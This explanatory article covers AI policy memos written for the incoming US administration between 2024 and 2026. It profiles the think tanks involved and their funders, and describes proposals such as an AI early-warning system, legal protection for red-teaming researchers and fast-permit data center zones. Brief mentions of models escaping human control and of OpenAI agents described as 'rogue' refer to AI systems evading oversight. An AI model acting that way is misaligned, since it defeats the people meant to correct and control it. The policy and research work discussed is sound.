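# AI policy proposals prepared for a new US administration, 2024 to 2026, and which were adopted

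## What transition-ready memos are, who writes them and who pays

A transition-ready memo is a short policy proposal for an incoming US administration. It names the official who should act, their legal authority and the steps to take, so that a new official can use it in their first weeks without ordering further study. The practice is older than AI policy. After the 1980 election, the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, gave Ronald Reagan's team a book-length set of proposals called *Mandate for Leadership*.

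Between 2024 and 2026, several groups that worry about the risks of advanced AI did something similar on a smaller scale. They wrote proposals on data center security, AI chip smuggling, testing of the most capable models and other topics. Some of what they asked for later appeared in federal policy, though it is harder to tell whether their proposals were the reason.

### What a new administration can do, and how fast

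A president-elect has about eleven weeks between the election and the inauguration. After that the White House must fill some 4,000 political posts, more than a thousand of which need Senate confirmation, so acting heads and career staff run many agencies for months.

A new administration usually starts by halting existing work. On 20 January 2025 Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, the center of Joe Biden's AI policy, and froze new regulations. In *Trump’s Week One Actions on AI, What’s Affected, and What Comes Next?*, the Washington advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation described that week how career staff respond when a president repeals an order. They expect to start nothing new, wind down whatever the incoming team dislikes, and resume a program only once that team has reaffirmed it.

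How well a policy survives this depends a good deal on its legal form. Americans for Responsible Innovation sorted the results of Biden's order into finished projects, guidelines, programs and regulations, and expected only the finished projects to be fairly safe. The regulations were in the worst position. In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, proposed requiring companies to report on their frontier models, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models of the time. BIS never issued a final rule, so the freeze applied to the proposal. The US AI Safety Institute (AISI), which evaluated models, survived the repeal because the Commerce Department had set it up under its own long-standing powers and not under the order. The legal authority a memo proposes using therefore affects how long the policy will last.

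The tools differ in legal force. A strategy, such as the AI Action Plan that the White House published on 23 July 2025, recommends actions to agencies but does not bind them. An executive order binds agencies, but a later president can revoke it, as Trump did with Biden's order on AI. A regulation can bind companies, but issuing one often takes a year or more. A statute stays in force when the president changes, but Congress has to pass it.

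A request for information (RFI), a formal government call for public comment, comes before any of these. It is sometimes confused with the comment stage of rulemaking. In notice-and-comment rulemaking, under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, an agency publishes a proposed rule, takes comments, and then publishes a final rule with its reasons. The agency must answer significant comments, and a court can strike down the rule if it does not. An RFI has no draft text to comment on, and the agency need not answer the comments or issue a rule afterward.

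So an RFI, unlike a rulemaking, usually leaves no record of how submissions affected the decision. An official can copy a paragraph from a submission without citing it, or ignore every submission. When the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) used an RFI to gather ideas for the Action Plan in early 2025, it received 10,068 submissions, according to the Institute for Progress' *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025).

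### Why write before anyone asks

The usual justification for writing proposals early comes from the political scientist John Kingdon, whose 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* studied how issues rise in the US federal government. As DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis summarize it in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, three streams of activity run more or less separately. In the problem stream, issues compete for officials' attention. In the policy stream, people inside and outside government develop ideas and solutions, often without a particular crisis in mind. The political stream includes elections, the public mood and other things that make officials willing or unwilling to act. Occasionally a "policy window" opens, during which someone can join the three. Kingdon called the people who do this policy entrepreneurs. They invest time and money in a solution, then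 try to show that it answers whatever problem officials currently care about.

Transition-ready memos offer a solution before a government has noticed the problem and commissioned one, which reverses the order most people expect. *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs* (Cairney, 2018) explains why the expected order fails. Attention moves quickly from issue to issue, while a workable proposal can take years or decades to develop and become acceptable to the people who must live with it. By the time a window opens, in Kingdon's words, "it is too late to develop a new proposal from scratch."

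Kingdon listed election results and changes of administration among the events that open policy windows, and Cairney cites quantitative work on Canada by Michael Howlett in which elections opened them most often. Unlike a cyberattack or a scandal, an election has a date known in advance, so a group can have its proposals finished by November.

Cairney also advises wording proposals to fit what officials already believe, because more evidence on a problem they have not accepted may only put them off. In January 2025 the new president set the test for AI policies, which was whether they would "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Americans for Responsible Innovation guessed at once that AISI would need at least a new name that included innovation and American leadership. The Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. Groups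 that wanted model testing for safety reasons had a strong incentive to argue for it on grounds of security and competition with China.

The theory has critics, including some researchers who use it. DeLeo and colleagues report complaints that many studies borrow Kingdon's vocabulary without agreeing on what the words mean. The theory is also easy to apply after the fact, since any policy that passed can be said to have found its window. It also casts doubt on claims that a particular memo produced a policy. Kingdon pictured ideas in a "primeval soup", where one person proposes something and many others modify it before anyone in power picks it up. If he is right, a sentence in a federal strategy may resemble a memo because both drew on ideas that were already circulating.

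### The groups and their funders

A safety-minded group here means any organisation with a stated aim of reducing severe risks from advanced AI. These groups disagree about how fast AI should develop, so the definition includes those that want it to develop faster.

One recurring funder is Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Most of its money comes from the Facebook fortune of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* puts its total spending since 2014 at about $7 billion. Its founders and early staff sympathised with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out by evidence and argument how to do the most good. Many in the movement regard advanced AI as a threat to human survival.

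Manhattan Project scientists founded the **Federation of American Scientists (FAS)** in 1945. It works on many areas of science policy, including AI. In its *Day One Project*, which started in 2019, outside experts submit ideas, and FAS staff help them write memos of two or three pages and find officials who might act on them. FAS says the project has "inspired" over $2.6 billion in federal investment and four executive actions. Both the figures and the claim that the project led to these results are FAS's own.

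The Day One Project's early funding had little to do with AI risk. Ford Foundation's *Core support for the Day One Project policy accelerator* (2020) records $300,000, and Gates Foundation's *Federation of American Scientists, DBA Day One Project* (2021) records $1,271,502 over 41 months, with postsecondary education as one of its topics. The Future of Life Institute later funded work on AI risk. Federation of American Scientists' *FAS Receives $1.5 Million Grant on The Artificial Intelligence / Global Risk Nexus* (2024) announces the grant, which runs for 18 months and supports work on AI and nuclear weapons, biosecurity, military autonomy and cyber security.

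The **Institute for Progress (IFP)** dates from 2022 and works on innovation policy, including immigration and how government funds science. On AI, it supports both faster building and stronger security. Giving Green, a climate funder that supports IFP, lists technical assistance to federal agencies and briefings on Capitol Hill among IFP's methods (*Institute for Progress*, 2025). Open Philanthropy helped to found IFP and granted it $2,215,000 (*Institute for Progress*, 2021), then $9,341,660 over three years (Open Philanthropy, 2023). It classified both grants under innovation policy rather than AI risk. Open Philanthropy explained its innovation policy program by saying that even well-intentioned regulation can slow progress and raise costs, an unexpected position for a funder accused of supporting AI pessimism.

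**Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS).** IAPS puts safety first and expresses it largely as national security; in Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Securing a Positive Future in a World With Powerful AI* it speaks of "strategic competition with adversaries who may misuse AI". It operates under the legal umbrella of Rethink Priorities, a California think tank. Open Philanthropy gave it $2,916,898 in January 2024 for salaries and running costs, and Open Philanthropy (2024) added $828,049 that April. A much larger grant followed a year later, $11,510,081 over two years, according to Good Ventures' *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy* (2025). (Good Ventures is Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation.)

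The **Foundation for American Innovation (FAI)** is a right-leaning technology think tank with closer ties to Republicans than the other groups have. It favours rapid AI development and has also done safety work. Open Philanthropy gave it $552,500 in June 2023 for research and advocacy "intended to improve AI safety", and another $423,500 in July 2024. Good Ventures' *Foundation for American Innovation* (2024) labels the second grant an exit grant, which means the funder was already ending its support before the 2024 election.

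**Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI)** lobbies Congress for AI safeguards. Its president is Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman. Open Philanthropy gave $3 million over two years to the Center for Responsible Innovation, a charity linked to ARI. The grant entry does not name ARI, so it does not prove that any of the money reached ARI.

Of these groups, the **Future of Life Institute (FLI)** is the most openly opposed to rapid AI development. In 2023 it organised the open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the largest models. It also makes grants, and its entry for the FAS grant, *Federation of American Scientists (FAS)*, lists the same sum and purpose as the FAS announcement.

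**The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI)** is a legal research group that prioritizes safety. It studies what existing law permits and how new rules would work, the part of a memo that generalists most often get wrong.

The Open Philanthropy grants above total about $30.8 million for four organisations. Not all of that paid for AI policy, because IFP's $11.6 million also covered its work on immigration and science funding.

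### The dispute over donor influence

The objection that this money buys policy predates the second Trump administration. In October 2023, *Fortune* reported on a *Politico* investigation that found Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks (Lazzaro, 2023). Critics worried that people who shared a donor's view of which risks matter were helping to write the rules, and that talk of distant catastrophe would crowd out rules on harms that companies were already causing.

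In November 2025, David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, made the broader claim that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" had spent $1 billion manufacturing public distrust of AI (Roytburg, 2025, *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*). Sacks relied on Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has mapped hundreds of organisations concerned with AI risk and traced much of their money to a few donors, of which Open Philanthropy is by far the largest. He also cited a poll in which 83% of Chinese respondents and 39% of Americans thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms.

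The funding map is stronger evidence than the poll, which is weak because China and the United States differ in many ways besides the presence of American philanthropists. An Open Philanthropy spokesperson told Roytburg that AI had enormous potential and posed unprecedented risks, "a view shared by leaders across the political spectrum", and that the organisation supported nonpartisan work on both. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, replied more pointedly that most people's fears about AI concern cheating, bias and jobs, while the billionaires fund work on other risks. He added that rich people's belief that a risk is serious is no reason to doubt it.

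By September 2026 the quarrel had reached the Pentagon. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) quotes a Department of War post that read "Americanism, not effective altruism" and notes that anti-AI feeling seemed to grow during the campaign against the movement. The same month, Crozier (2026) wrote in the *Washington Examiner* article *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* that allies of the AI company Anthropic were backing organisations that warn about AI. The suspicion here is that Anthropic's allies may be paying for warnings that help the company commercially.

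Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, has responded, "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation." He argues that philanthropy can pay for safeguards sooner than government will, and that nobody should want the labs to regulate themselves. TNW, which reports these remarks, still sees a structural problem, because the next large wave of money for AI safety will come from shares in OpenAI and Anthropic, whose systems the grantees examine.

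The think tanks defend themselves by citing their rules about whose money they take. The Institute for Progress accepts no money from corporations or foreign governments. It names the Sloan Foundation, Arnold Ventures and the Smith Richardson Foundation as funders alongside Open Philanthropy, and says the vast majority of its funding is not tied to a project. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy refuses money from for-profit organisations and any funding it believes might compromise its independence.

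These rules partly answer the objection. They prevent an AI company from paying directly for a favourable memo, and unrestricted money makes it harder for a donor to order a particular conclusion. But they do not stop a donor who never edits a word from deciding which think tanks exist and how large they grow, and a group that hopes for renewal knows what its donor cares about. However, none of the grant entries or press reports above shows a funder dictating the content of a proposal, and a funder that pays IFP to speed things up and IAPS to guard against disaster does not look much like it is leading a single campaign.

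Because IFP and IAPS share funding, a recommendation they both make is weaker evidence for a measure than agreement between two groups with nothing in common. They may have reached the same view separately, or they may have picked it up at the same workshops.

AI companies, executives and investors also gave over $180 million to industry-affiliated political groups ahead of the 2026 midterm elections, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). That is about six times the Open Philanthropy grants listed above, though it funds election campaigns rather than think tank salaries. Election money supports both sides of the debate over regulation. By October 2026, safety-minded political committees had become a major funding force, according to Hashim and Irwin's *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (2026), while the best-known committee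 opposed to regulation had reported no new donations for a quarter.

### Four levels of uptake

"Adopted" can mean several things. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) counts an idea as successful once a government has selected it over its rivals and made it formal policy. That definition is reasonable for political science, but it includes ideas that never solve the problem. Cairney warns that policymakers in a hurry often choose vague solutions to ill-defined problems, and that the opportunity to act can then pass with only a commitment to do something. The cases here are therefore sorted into four levels of adoption.

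A hypothetical memo proposes that the Commerce Department keep a national register of AI failures in hospitals, so that hospitals in Texas can learn about a fault already found in Ohio.

1. **Matching text in a strategy.** A White House plan says that agencies should explore better reporting of AI failures in medicine. Nobody has to do anything.
2. **A binding instruction.** An executive order tells the Secretary of Commerce to open a register within 180 days. The secretary now has a duty and a deadline, which agencies do sometimes miss.
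3. **An administrative output.** The department publishes a reporting form and opens the register. Something exists that did not exist before, even if no hospital has used it.
4. **A working result.** Hospitals file reports, an engineer spots a pattern in them, and a manufacturer repairs the fault.

A policy does not have to go through the levels in order. An agency can set up a register that no strategy mentioned, and Congress can require one over a president's objections.

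The levels measure how far an idea got, but they don't identify who was responsible. If the register opens and works, the memo's author may have persuaded someone, but the department may also have planned the register for years, or a hospital association may have asked for it in the same month. The memo's date shows only that it came first. Better evidence of cause would be an official who credits the memo, a drafter of the order who had helped write the memo, or an unusual detail, such as the 180 days, that appears only in those two documents.

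### Main events, August 2024 to October 2026

- **29 August 2024:** AISI announces agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models.
- **September 2024:** BIS proposes that developers report on frontier models; FLI funds FAS's work on AI and global risk.
- **5 November 2024:** Donald Trump wins the presidential election.
- **14 January 2025:** Joe Biden signs an order to speed up AI data centers on federal land.
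- **20 January 2025:** Trump takes office, revokes Biden's main AI order and freezes new regulations.
- **23 January 2025:** Trump orders his advisers to write an AI Action Plan.
- **6 February 2025:** OSTP's request for information on the plan appears, with a deadline of 15 March.
- **April 2025:** OSTP publishes the submissions.
- **June 2025:** The Commerce Department renames AISI as CAISI.
- **23 July 2025:** The White House publishes the AI Action Plan.
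- **November 2025:** Open Philanthropy becomes Coefficient Giving; Sacks attacks the funders of AI safety groups.
- **11 December 2025:** Trump signs an order against state AI laws.
- **June 2026:** With Sacks already gone from the White House, his colleague Sriram Krishnan prepares to leave too, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026).
- **August 2026:** A draft order for an industry self-regulatory body stalls, as reported in The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*.
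- **August 2026:** The White House declines to publish its framework for testing AI models, which draws the criticism in Transformer's *A secret AI framework won’t work*.
- **September 2026:** Defense officials publicly attack effective altruism.
- **October 2026:** A federal body called the Super Intelligence Force meets for the first time and commissions a report on AI risk, Hashim and Irwin report.

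## 2024: the Day One Project's memos on AI

FAS planned the Day One Project as a one-time effort to collect 100 science and technology proposals before the 2020 election and give them to the winner in January 2021. Not knowing who would win, it looked for ideas that both parties might support. In one early memo, Michael Stebbins and Geoffrey Ling proposed a health research agency modeled on DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research.

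The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) continued the project after that election. By March 2024 it had, by its own count, run 18 accelerators (group courses in writing and promoting a memo), whose 183 participants had produced 132 more memos and recommendations. FAS's chief executive, Daniel Correa, gave these figures in the essay announcing a new round, Day One 2025. He called the coming election a "massive policy window" and wanted ideas for "a new or second-term administration".

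The first call for ideas closed on 28 June 2024 (Feliú-Mójer, *Submit science policy ideas to The Day One Project*), while Joe Biden was still running for re-election. The page that collects the memos, the Federation of American Scientists' *Day One 2025* (2024), dates from 20 August, eleven weeks before the election. Many of the AI memos came out after Donald Trump had won, and at least four came out after his inauguration, the last in mid-March 2025.

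### How an outsider's idea becomes a memo

Anyone may respond to the Federation of American Scientists' open call by sending a pitch of up to 350 words, with a few sentences on the problem, the opportunity and the plan of action. Staff review the pitches every two weeks and choose the most promising. They then exchange drafts with the author, who should expect to spend 10 to 15 hours on this over a couple of months. They also introduce the author to "idea customers", people who could help put the proposal into practice.

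The author has to answer a fixed set of questions, which appear in Federation of American Scientists' *Turning big ideas into real-world impact*:

- What is the idea, and what research supports it?
- Which problem in society would it address?
- Why is the problem urgent, and why act now?
- Who would decide on it, and what steps would they take?
- What would become possible if it worked?

The question of who decides is probably the hardest for a researcher, who may know a great deal about how AI systems leak private data but not whether Congress, a regulator or a procurement office could do anything about it.

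FAS limits finished memos to 1,000 words, which most people can read in four or five minutes, but it does not enforce the limit strictly. It lists reading times of 5 to 12 minutes for most of the Day One 2025 memos and 29 minutes for one on manufacturing.

Nearly half of the AI memos came from a separate AI Legislation Policy Sprint, which FAS ran in early 2024 because Congress had passed none of the many AI frameworks and bills before it. FAS's *Share Your Ideas for AI Legislation* offered $1,500 for each accepted proposal of up to 3,000 words, along with a mentor, technical editing and the prospect of pitching to congressional staff. FAS warned applicants that it could not guarantee anyone would take up their recommendations. It collected the sprint's 15 memos, six of them on education, in *New Legislative Proposals to Deploy Artificial Intelligence Strategically* (2024).

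### What the AI memos asked for

FAS later combined 13 of those 15 memos with newer ones in a portfolio for the next government, Federation of American Scientists' *Bold Emerging Technologies and Artificial Intelligence Policy for 2025 and Beyond*. It holds 27 memos under four headings. These examples show the range:

| Heading | Subject and author | Who should act | What they should do |
|---|---|---|---|
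| AI safety | Detecting fake media (Di Cooke) | National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) | Set up university research centers, a database of synthetic content and prize competitions |
| AI safety | Tracing AI-written text (Marilyn Zhang) | AISI | Issue guidance on showing readers a text's origin within one click |
| Privacy and equity | Children's voice recordings (Satwik Dutta) | Congress | Clarify how companies may use audio files and when they must delete them |
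| Privacy and equity | Bias in classroom AI (John Whitmer and Maggie Beiting-Parrish) | Department of Education | Create a national resource that includes independent fairness reviews |
| Government capacity | Buying AI (Clara Langevin) | General Services Administration | Build an online guide to each stage of a federal purchase |
| Government capacity | AI in federal grants (Dan Bateyko) | Agencies that award grants | Adopt trustworthy AI practices and enforce them against careless grantees |
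| Competitiveness | Visas for AI founders (Joel Burke) | Congress | Create a visa for founders whose technology has military uses |
| Competitiveness | AI and antitrust (Shivam Saran) | Federal Trade Commission and Justice Department | Make merging companies disclose the AI they use, and hire AI experts |

In another memo in the competitiveness group, Dean Ball, later an OSTP adviser, proposed that the Department of Energy build automated laboratories for materials science.

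Most of the memos name an agency, or simply Congress, rather than an individual official. "Safety" is a broad heading. Only two of the six memos under it deal mainly with dangerous capabilities or hidden flaws in advanced models, and the rest concern fake media, AI-written text, children and teacher training. FAS says each memo represents only its own authors' views, so the portfolio is not an FAS program, and a policy that matches one memo is not evidence that FAS as a whole got what it wanted.

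### The early warning system

Three researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Kraprayoon, O’Brien and Ee, wrote the portfolio's most detailed plan for severe risks, which the Federation of American Scientists published as *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security and Public Safety*. (FAS's portfolio misprints Shaun Ee's surname as Lee.)

The memos start from the fact that AI companies in 2024 were already testing their most advanced models for dual-use capabilities, which could seriously threaten security or public safety but may also help people defend against such threats. For example, the ability to find flaws in software is dual-use because an attacker can exploit the flaws and the software's owner can repair them. No one had settled what should happen once a company found such a capability.

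Biden's Executive Order 14110 covered part of this by making developers of the largest models report test results to BIS, the export control office. But BIS was not instructed to coordinate a response, had too few resources to do so, and passed little information to the rest of government. An independent researcher had no obvious place to send a finding and might post it online. A company might keep quiet for fear of leaking trade secrets or inviting liability. No agency was clearly responsible for responding to a given kind of threat.

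Kraprayoon and colleagues warned that the next administration might overturn the reporting duty, or that a court might reject its legal basis. That basis was the Defense Production Act, which gives presidents powers over industry for national defense.

Their system has three roles. Finders discover a capability, a coordinator collects and sorts the reports, and defenders act on them. They illustrate it with a hypothetical case:

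1. During development, a company finds that its new model can detect and exploit weaknesses in simulated IT systems without human help.
2. The company reports this to the coordinator, a new office inside BIS. It describes the tests it ran, its safeguards and the computing power it used. It leaves out the model's architecture, training data and training methods, which a competitor might want to steal.
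3. The office sends the report to the agency in charge of that kind of risk, in this case the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).
4. CISA confirms that the model can find flaws in some older systems. It then signs a contract with the developer and with infrastructure companies to find and patch those flaws regularly.

The point is to gain time, so that the patching starts before the capability leaks or becomes public.

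Congress would have to create and fund the BIS office and require developers to report to it. The office would also need rules that protect whistleblowers and prevent trade secrets from being released through public records requests. Where existing law fell short, Congress could borrow from the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which shields companies from antitrust claims and some regulatory liability when they share information.

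Congress would also name an agency to lead a working group on each kind of threat: chemical, biological, nuclear and cyber weapons, political manipulation, and models that escape human control. AISI would handle any threat outside these categories. Decisions on threats that could kill hundreds or thousands of people would go up to the president and the National Security Council.

The reporting duty would apply to any model trained with more than 10^26 floating-point operations, a measure of the total arithmetic done in training. Only a few companies would reach that threshold. Because training compute is a rough indicator of danger, the memo proposes giving officials legal authority to change the threshold. They could lower it to 10^25 if developers learned to build equally capable models with less computing power, or raise it to 10^27 if models at the threshold turned out to be harmless.

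Kraprayoon and colleagues estimated the office's initial cost at $8 million a year for 100 to 1,000 reports, or $8,000 to $80,000 per report. They expected most of the early reports to come from five to ten companies.

The memo concedes that the companies understand these models better than the government does, and suggests that a nonprofit such as MITRE, which runs research centers for the government, could coordinate if no federal office could. It also concedes that the models of 2024 gave no immediate cause for concern, which is why the proposed office is so small. The office would serve as a warning system, and Congress could enlarge it if the evidence of danger grew.

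The warning about the executive order came true within months. Trump revoked the order on his first day, "as expected" in the words of GovWin IQ's *The New Administration Takes Immediate Executive Action on Federal Technology*, and Congress had not passed a law to replace it. This weakened the case for BIS, because a main argument had been that BIS already received the reports, which it did under the revoked order. AISI, which the memo lists as an alternative home, outlasted the order under a new name. In 2026 Oman Observer's *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* still called for an early-warning mechanism, though by then federal orders on frontier models resembled parts of the 2024 design.

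### Protecting researchers and funding NIST

An early warning system needs people outside the companies free to look for problems. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, argued that the companies' terms of service discourage this, since a researcher who shows that a chatbot is unsafe may lose their account or face legal action. The same three had worked on a larger academic study, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024). Red teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its flaws. More than 350 researchers and advocates had signed an open letter asking for protection.

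Their memo makes two recommendations, one building on an existing law and the other on an existing bill. The defense authorization act for 2024 required the Pentagon's chief AI officer to start a bug bounty, a program that pays outsiders for reporting flaws, but the program covered only security vulnerabilities. Klyman and colleagues drafted wording for the next year's act that would extend it to "unsafe model behaviors." They also wanted Congress to widen the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, a bill that would protect people who study social media, to cover generative AI.

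The memo proposing a safe harbor for AI researchers addresses the concern that more testing would make misuse easier. It argues that foreign adversaries will look for flaws anyway, and that the safe harbor would protect only researchers who follow strict rules. It also reports that several companies had said they would not change their policies until the government compelled them to.

Klyman, Longpre and colleagues were still making the case for outside testers' access in February 2025, when they wrote in *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* that AI companies often blocked safety research through their terms of service or suspended researchers who reported flaws. The issue was still on FAS's agenda in September 2026, when it published a memo proposing a clearinghouse to accredit AI auditors and assign them to audits.

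In the other memo, the Federation of American Scientists' *A NIST Foundation to Support the Agency's AI Mandate*, Aleksandra Srdanovic proposes that Congress authorize an independent charity to raise private money for NIST's work. NIST, which sets technical standards and housed AISI, the government's own testing body, had a budget of about $1 billion to $1.3 billion a year. Srdanovic notes that Congress had given the agency less than it asked for since 2022, and that it struggled to match private salaries. Her model is the CDC Foundation, which has raised $2.2 billion for public health programs since 1995.

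Srdanovic takes her AI examples from an earlier paper by the Institute for Progress. The June 2024 paper proposed using such a foundation to pay for technical fellowships, quick tests of new AI systems and large prizes for better benchmarks. The institute calculated that similar foundations raise an average of $67 for every federal dollar they receive.

Private donors may try to influence the work they fund, and Srdanovic gives two examples. Critics accused the National Football League of trying to influence who would carry out a brain injury study that it was funding through a similar foundation, and Coca-Cola gave money to the CDC Foundation for research on obesity and diet. She would bar donors from project decisions, make them disclose their interests and forbid anonymous gifts. The risk could be greater in AI. She names Open Philanthropy among the philanthropies interested in funding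 AI work, and critics already accuse it of having too much influence over AI policy. A colleague at FAS wrote in Tech Policy Press' *NIST Needs an Independent Foundation* that the proposal was "gaining traction", but that is less than the lowest level of uptake, which is matching text in a federal strategy.

### What FAS's $2.6 billion counts

Besides the $2.6 billion in federal investment and the four executive actions, FAS has claimed that the Day One Project "inspired" eight new federal initiatives. The AI memos described here cannot have led to any of this, because the Day One Project's *Changing Policy from a Noun to a Verb* already gave the same figures in spring 2024, while it was still inviting AI proposals due on 29 March.

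FAS does not break down the total, but the Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H) could account for almost all of it. In his March 2024 essay, Correa credits the Stebbins and Ling memo with laying out the case for the agency, which had by then received over $2.5 billion. Sekar and Gallo (2023), in *Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H)*, trace the agency's official start to Biden's budget request for 2022, after which Congress provided a first $1 billion.

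The memo probably mattered, because Biden's campaign adopted the proposal. However, the Suzanne Wright Foundation, a cancer charity, had proposed a similar agency in 2017, and Francis Collins, then head of the National Institutes of Health, was among those who promoted the idea to Congress. It is fair to say that the memo "inspired" the agency, but the $2.5 billion might have been provided without it.

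In other cases, the link between memo and policy is looser. Correa says that Lauren Shum's memo on leaded aviation fuel laid the groundwork "in part" for an October 2023 finding by the Environmental Protection Agency. He also cites Adam Marblestone and Sam Rodriques's memo on "focused research organizations", which led to a network supported mostly by philanthropists and, he says, inspired some federal programs. The Federation of American Scientists' (FAS) *FAS Annual Report 2023*, which includes the 2022 report, goes further and counts more than a dozen memos that "became law" in the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022. One of these, on testbeds for trustworthy AI, came from an accelerator that FAS ran with the Institute for Progress. But FAS also describes the act as the product of years of work by the science and policy communities, and elsewhere in the report says only that the act "reflected"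 the testbeds memo.

These successes also came mostly under the Biden administration, which was friendly to FAS. FAS was placing fellows in federal agencies and advising several of them, so its staff could follow up on its memos inside the agencies. By November 2026 FAS had replaced the figures on its Day One page with a general statement that the project had encouraged private innovation and regional development and brought talent into government.

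### Memos written for a different government

In mid-2024, many of the memo writers guessed wrongly that equity would remain a priority after the election. Leigh McCormack asked policymakers to reduce health disparities caused by AI tools that help doctors make decisions. Nicole Fuller and Lindsay Kubatzky, writing about software that monitors students with disabilities, wanted more money for the Department of Education's Office for Civil Rights. On his first day in office, Trump overturned Biden's equity policies, a decision that the Foundation for Government Accountability celebrated in *Killing DEI Means the American Dream Is Available to Everyone*.

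More of the 27 memos dealt with education than with any other subject. Some of the memos were failing to win support and were also losing the readers in government they were written for. By October 2025, the Federation of American Scientists was describing a federal government that was rethinking how it funds education research and how it structures the agencies responsible for education.

The Federation of American Scientists had advised its authors to expect this. Its *How Policy Entrepreneurs Can Seize the Presidential Transition Opportunity* recommends "adaptive strategies" and continual revision. Bateyko's memo on grants, published ten days after the inauguration, shows what that could look like. It opens with the Trump administration's opportunity to "spot wasteful spending", but it recommends that agencies check that the AI systems they fund are trustworthy, which would have suited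 Biden's officials just as well. The portfolio's introduction also tries to reach both audiences. It quotes Ronald Reagan and promises to cut waste, then presents a group of memos under the heading "Privacy and Tech Equity".

Proposals for model testing were easier to reword. An author can defend the same tests on grounds of safety, security or trade, but McCormack could not change the rationale in this way because reducing disparities was the proposal's purpose. In June 2025 the Federation of American Scientists published a proposal for a national center on AI "reliability and security" and presented it as a way to increase AI adoption. The Federation's *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* proposes a laboratory for the Commerce Department that would measure and evaluate models, find security risks and help with export controls. AISI had been set up to do much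 of this work.

### Later rounds

FAS also began paying more attention to what happens to proposals after publication. From January to June 2025, it ran a fellowship in which people who had written Day One proposals on AI safety worked part-time to win over officials, as described in FAS's *AI Safety Policy Entrepreneurship Fellowship*. More than 3,700 people applied to the fellowship program in 2026, according to FAS's *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*.

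In March 2026, the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) extended its memo format to a state. *Colorado Future Systems Policy Sprint* invited experts to write memos for Colorado's legislators and incoming governor from late April through July. FAS timed the memos for a change of administration, as it had in 2020 and 2024. AI was only one of the topics. One proposal would have Colorado require data centers to be clean, flexible and efficient, while others dealt with farming in the San Luis Valley and the state's shortage of doctors.

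FAS returned to equity in its next sprint, publishing ten memos on trust and fairness in AI in June 2026 as part of a two-year project with the Kapor Foundation. The call for proposals, the Federation of American Scientists' *Policy Sprint*, warns that algorithms already affect who gets healthcare, housing, jobs and public benefits, often without any way to appeal. In 2022 FAS had planned an accelerator with the Kapor Center on "racial equity in tech policy" for the Biden administration and Congress. The 2026 call instead uses the terms fairness, accountability and "inclusive governance".

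## 2024 to 2026: one data center proposal under two presidents

Companies train large AI models in data centers, on clusters of connected computers that work on the same job. By 2024 a single AI data center could use as much electricity as a city of 100,000 people, and companies were planning much bigger ones. That June the Institute for Progress (IFP) began a series of papers on where to build them. The series' opening page, *Compute in America* (2024), set three goals: build the data centers in the United States, develop new energy technologies to power them, and better protect AI models from theft.

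Tim Fist and Arnab Datta wrote the second and third papers. The second, from October 2024, covered the demand for power and the weak security of existing data centers. The third, the Institute for Progress' *Special Compute Zones*, contained their policy proposal. It came out in early 2025, after Joe Biden had signed an order on the same subject, and they addressed it to the new Trump administration.

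### Fast permits in return for strong security

A Special Compute Zone would be a region where the federal government helps companies quickly build clusters of at least 5 gigawatts. That is the output of several nuclear power plants, and about 50 times what the largest clusters used at the time. Data centers that answer users' requests tend to be near the users, but a training cluster can go wherever there is power. The zones could therefore be on federal land, beside nuclear plants or retiring coal plants, or in areas suited to geothermal power.

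Electricity is a small part of what an AI data center costs. The Institute for Progress calculated that a data center using Nvidia's H100 chips cost about $45,000 per chip to build, or $11,250 a year over a chip's typical four-year life. At 9 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity cost about $552 per chip a year, or 5% as much. So a company can afford to overpay for power, but it loses a lot of money if its chips sit idle.

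Companies could expect to wait, because a new transmission line took an average of ten years and the world's largest maker of gas turbines had reportedly sold out beyond 2030. In *Compute in America*, a talk on the series, Datta called permitting delays the main barrier and blamed them on the risk of lawsuits. He cited the Cardinal-Hickory transmission line, whose approval took a decade.

Newer energy sources also had trouble raising money. NuScale, which designs small nuclear reactors, had agreed to sell 26% of a planned plant's output to a group of utilities in Utah. After costs rose, it asked them to buy 80% at a price about 50% higher. They refused, and the project collapsed. IFP thought the government should bear some of this risk through loans.

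IFP wanted an "AI data center czar" to coordinate the agencies, and it named the laws they could use:

- Title I of the Defense Production Act lets the president give priority to orders that national defense needs. Makers of turbines and transformers would have to supply AI data centers before other customers.
- Title III of the same act allows federal loans and purchase agreements, which the government could offer on condition that companies improve their security.
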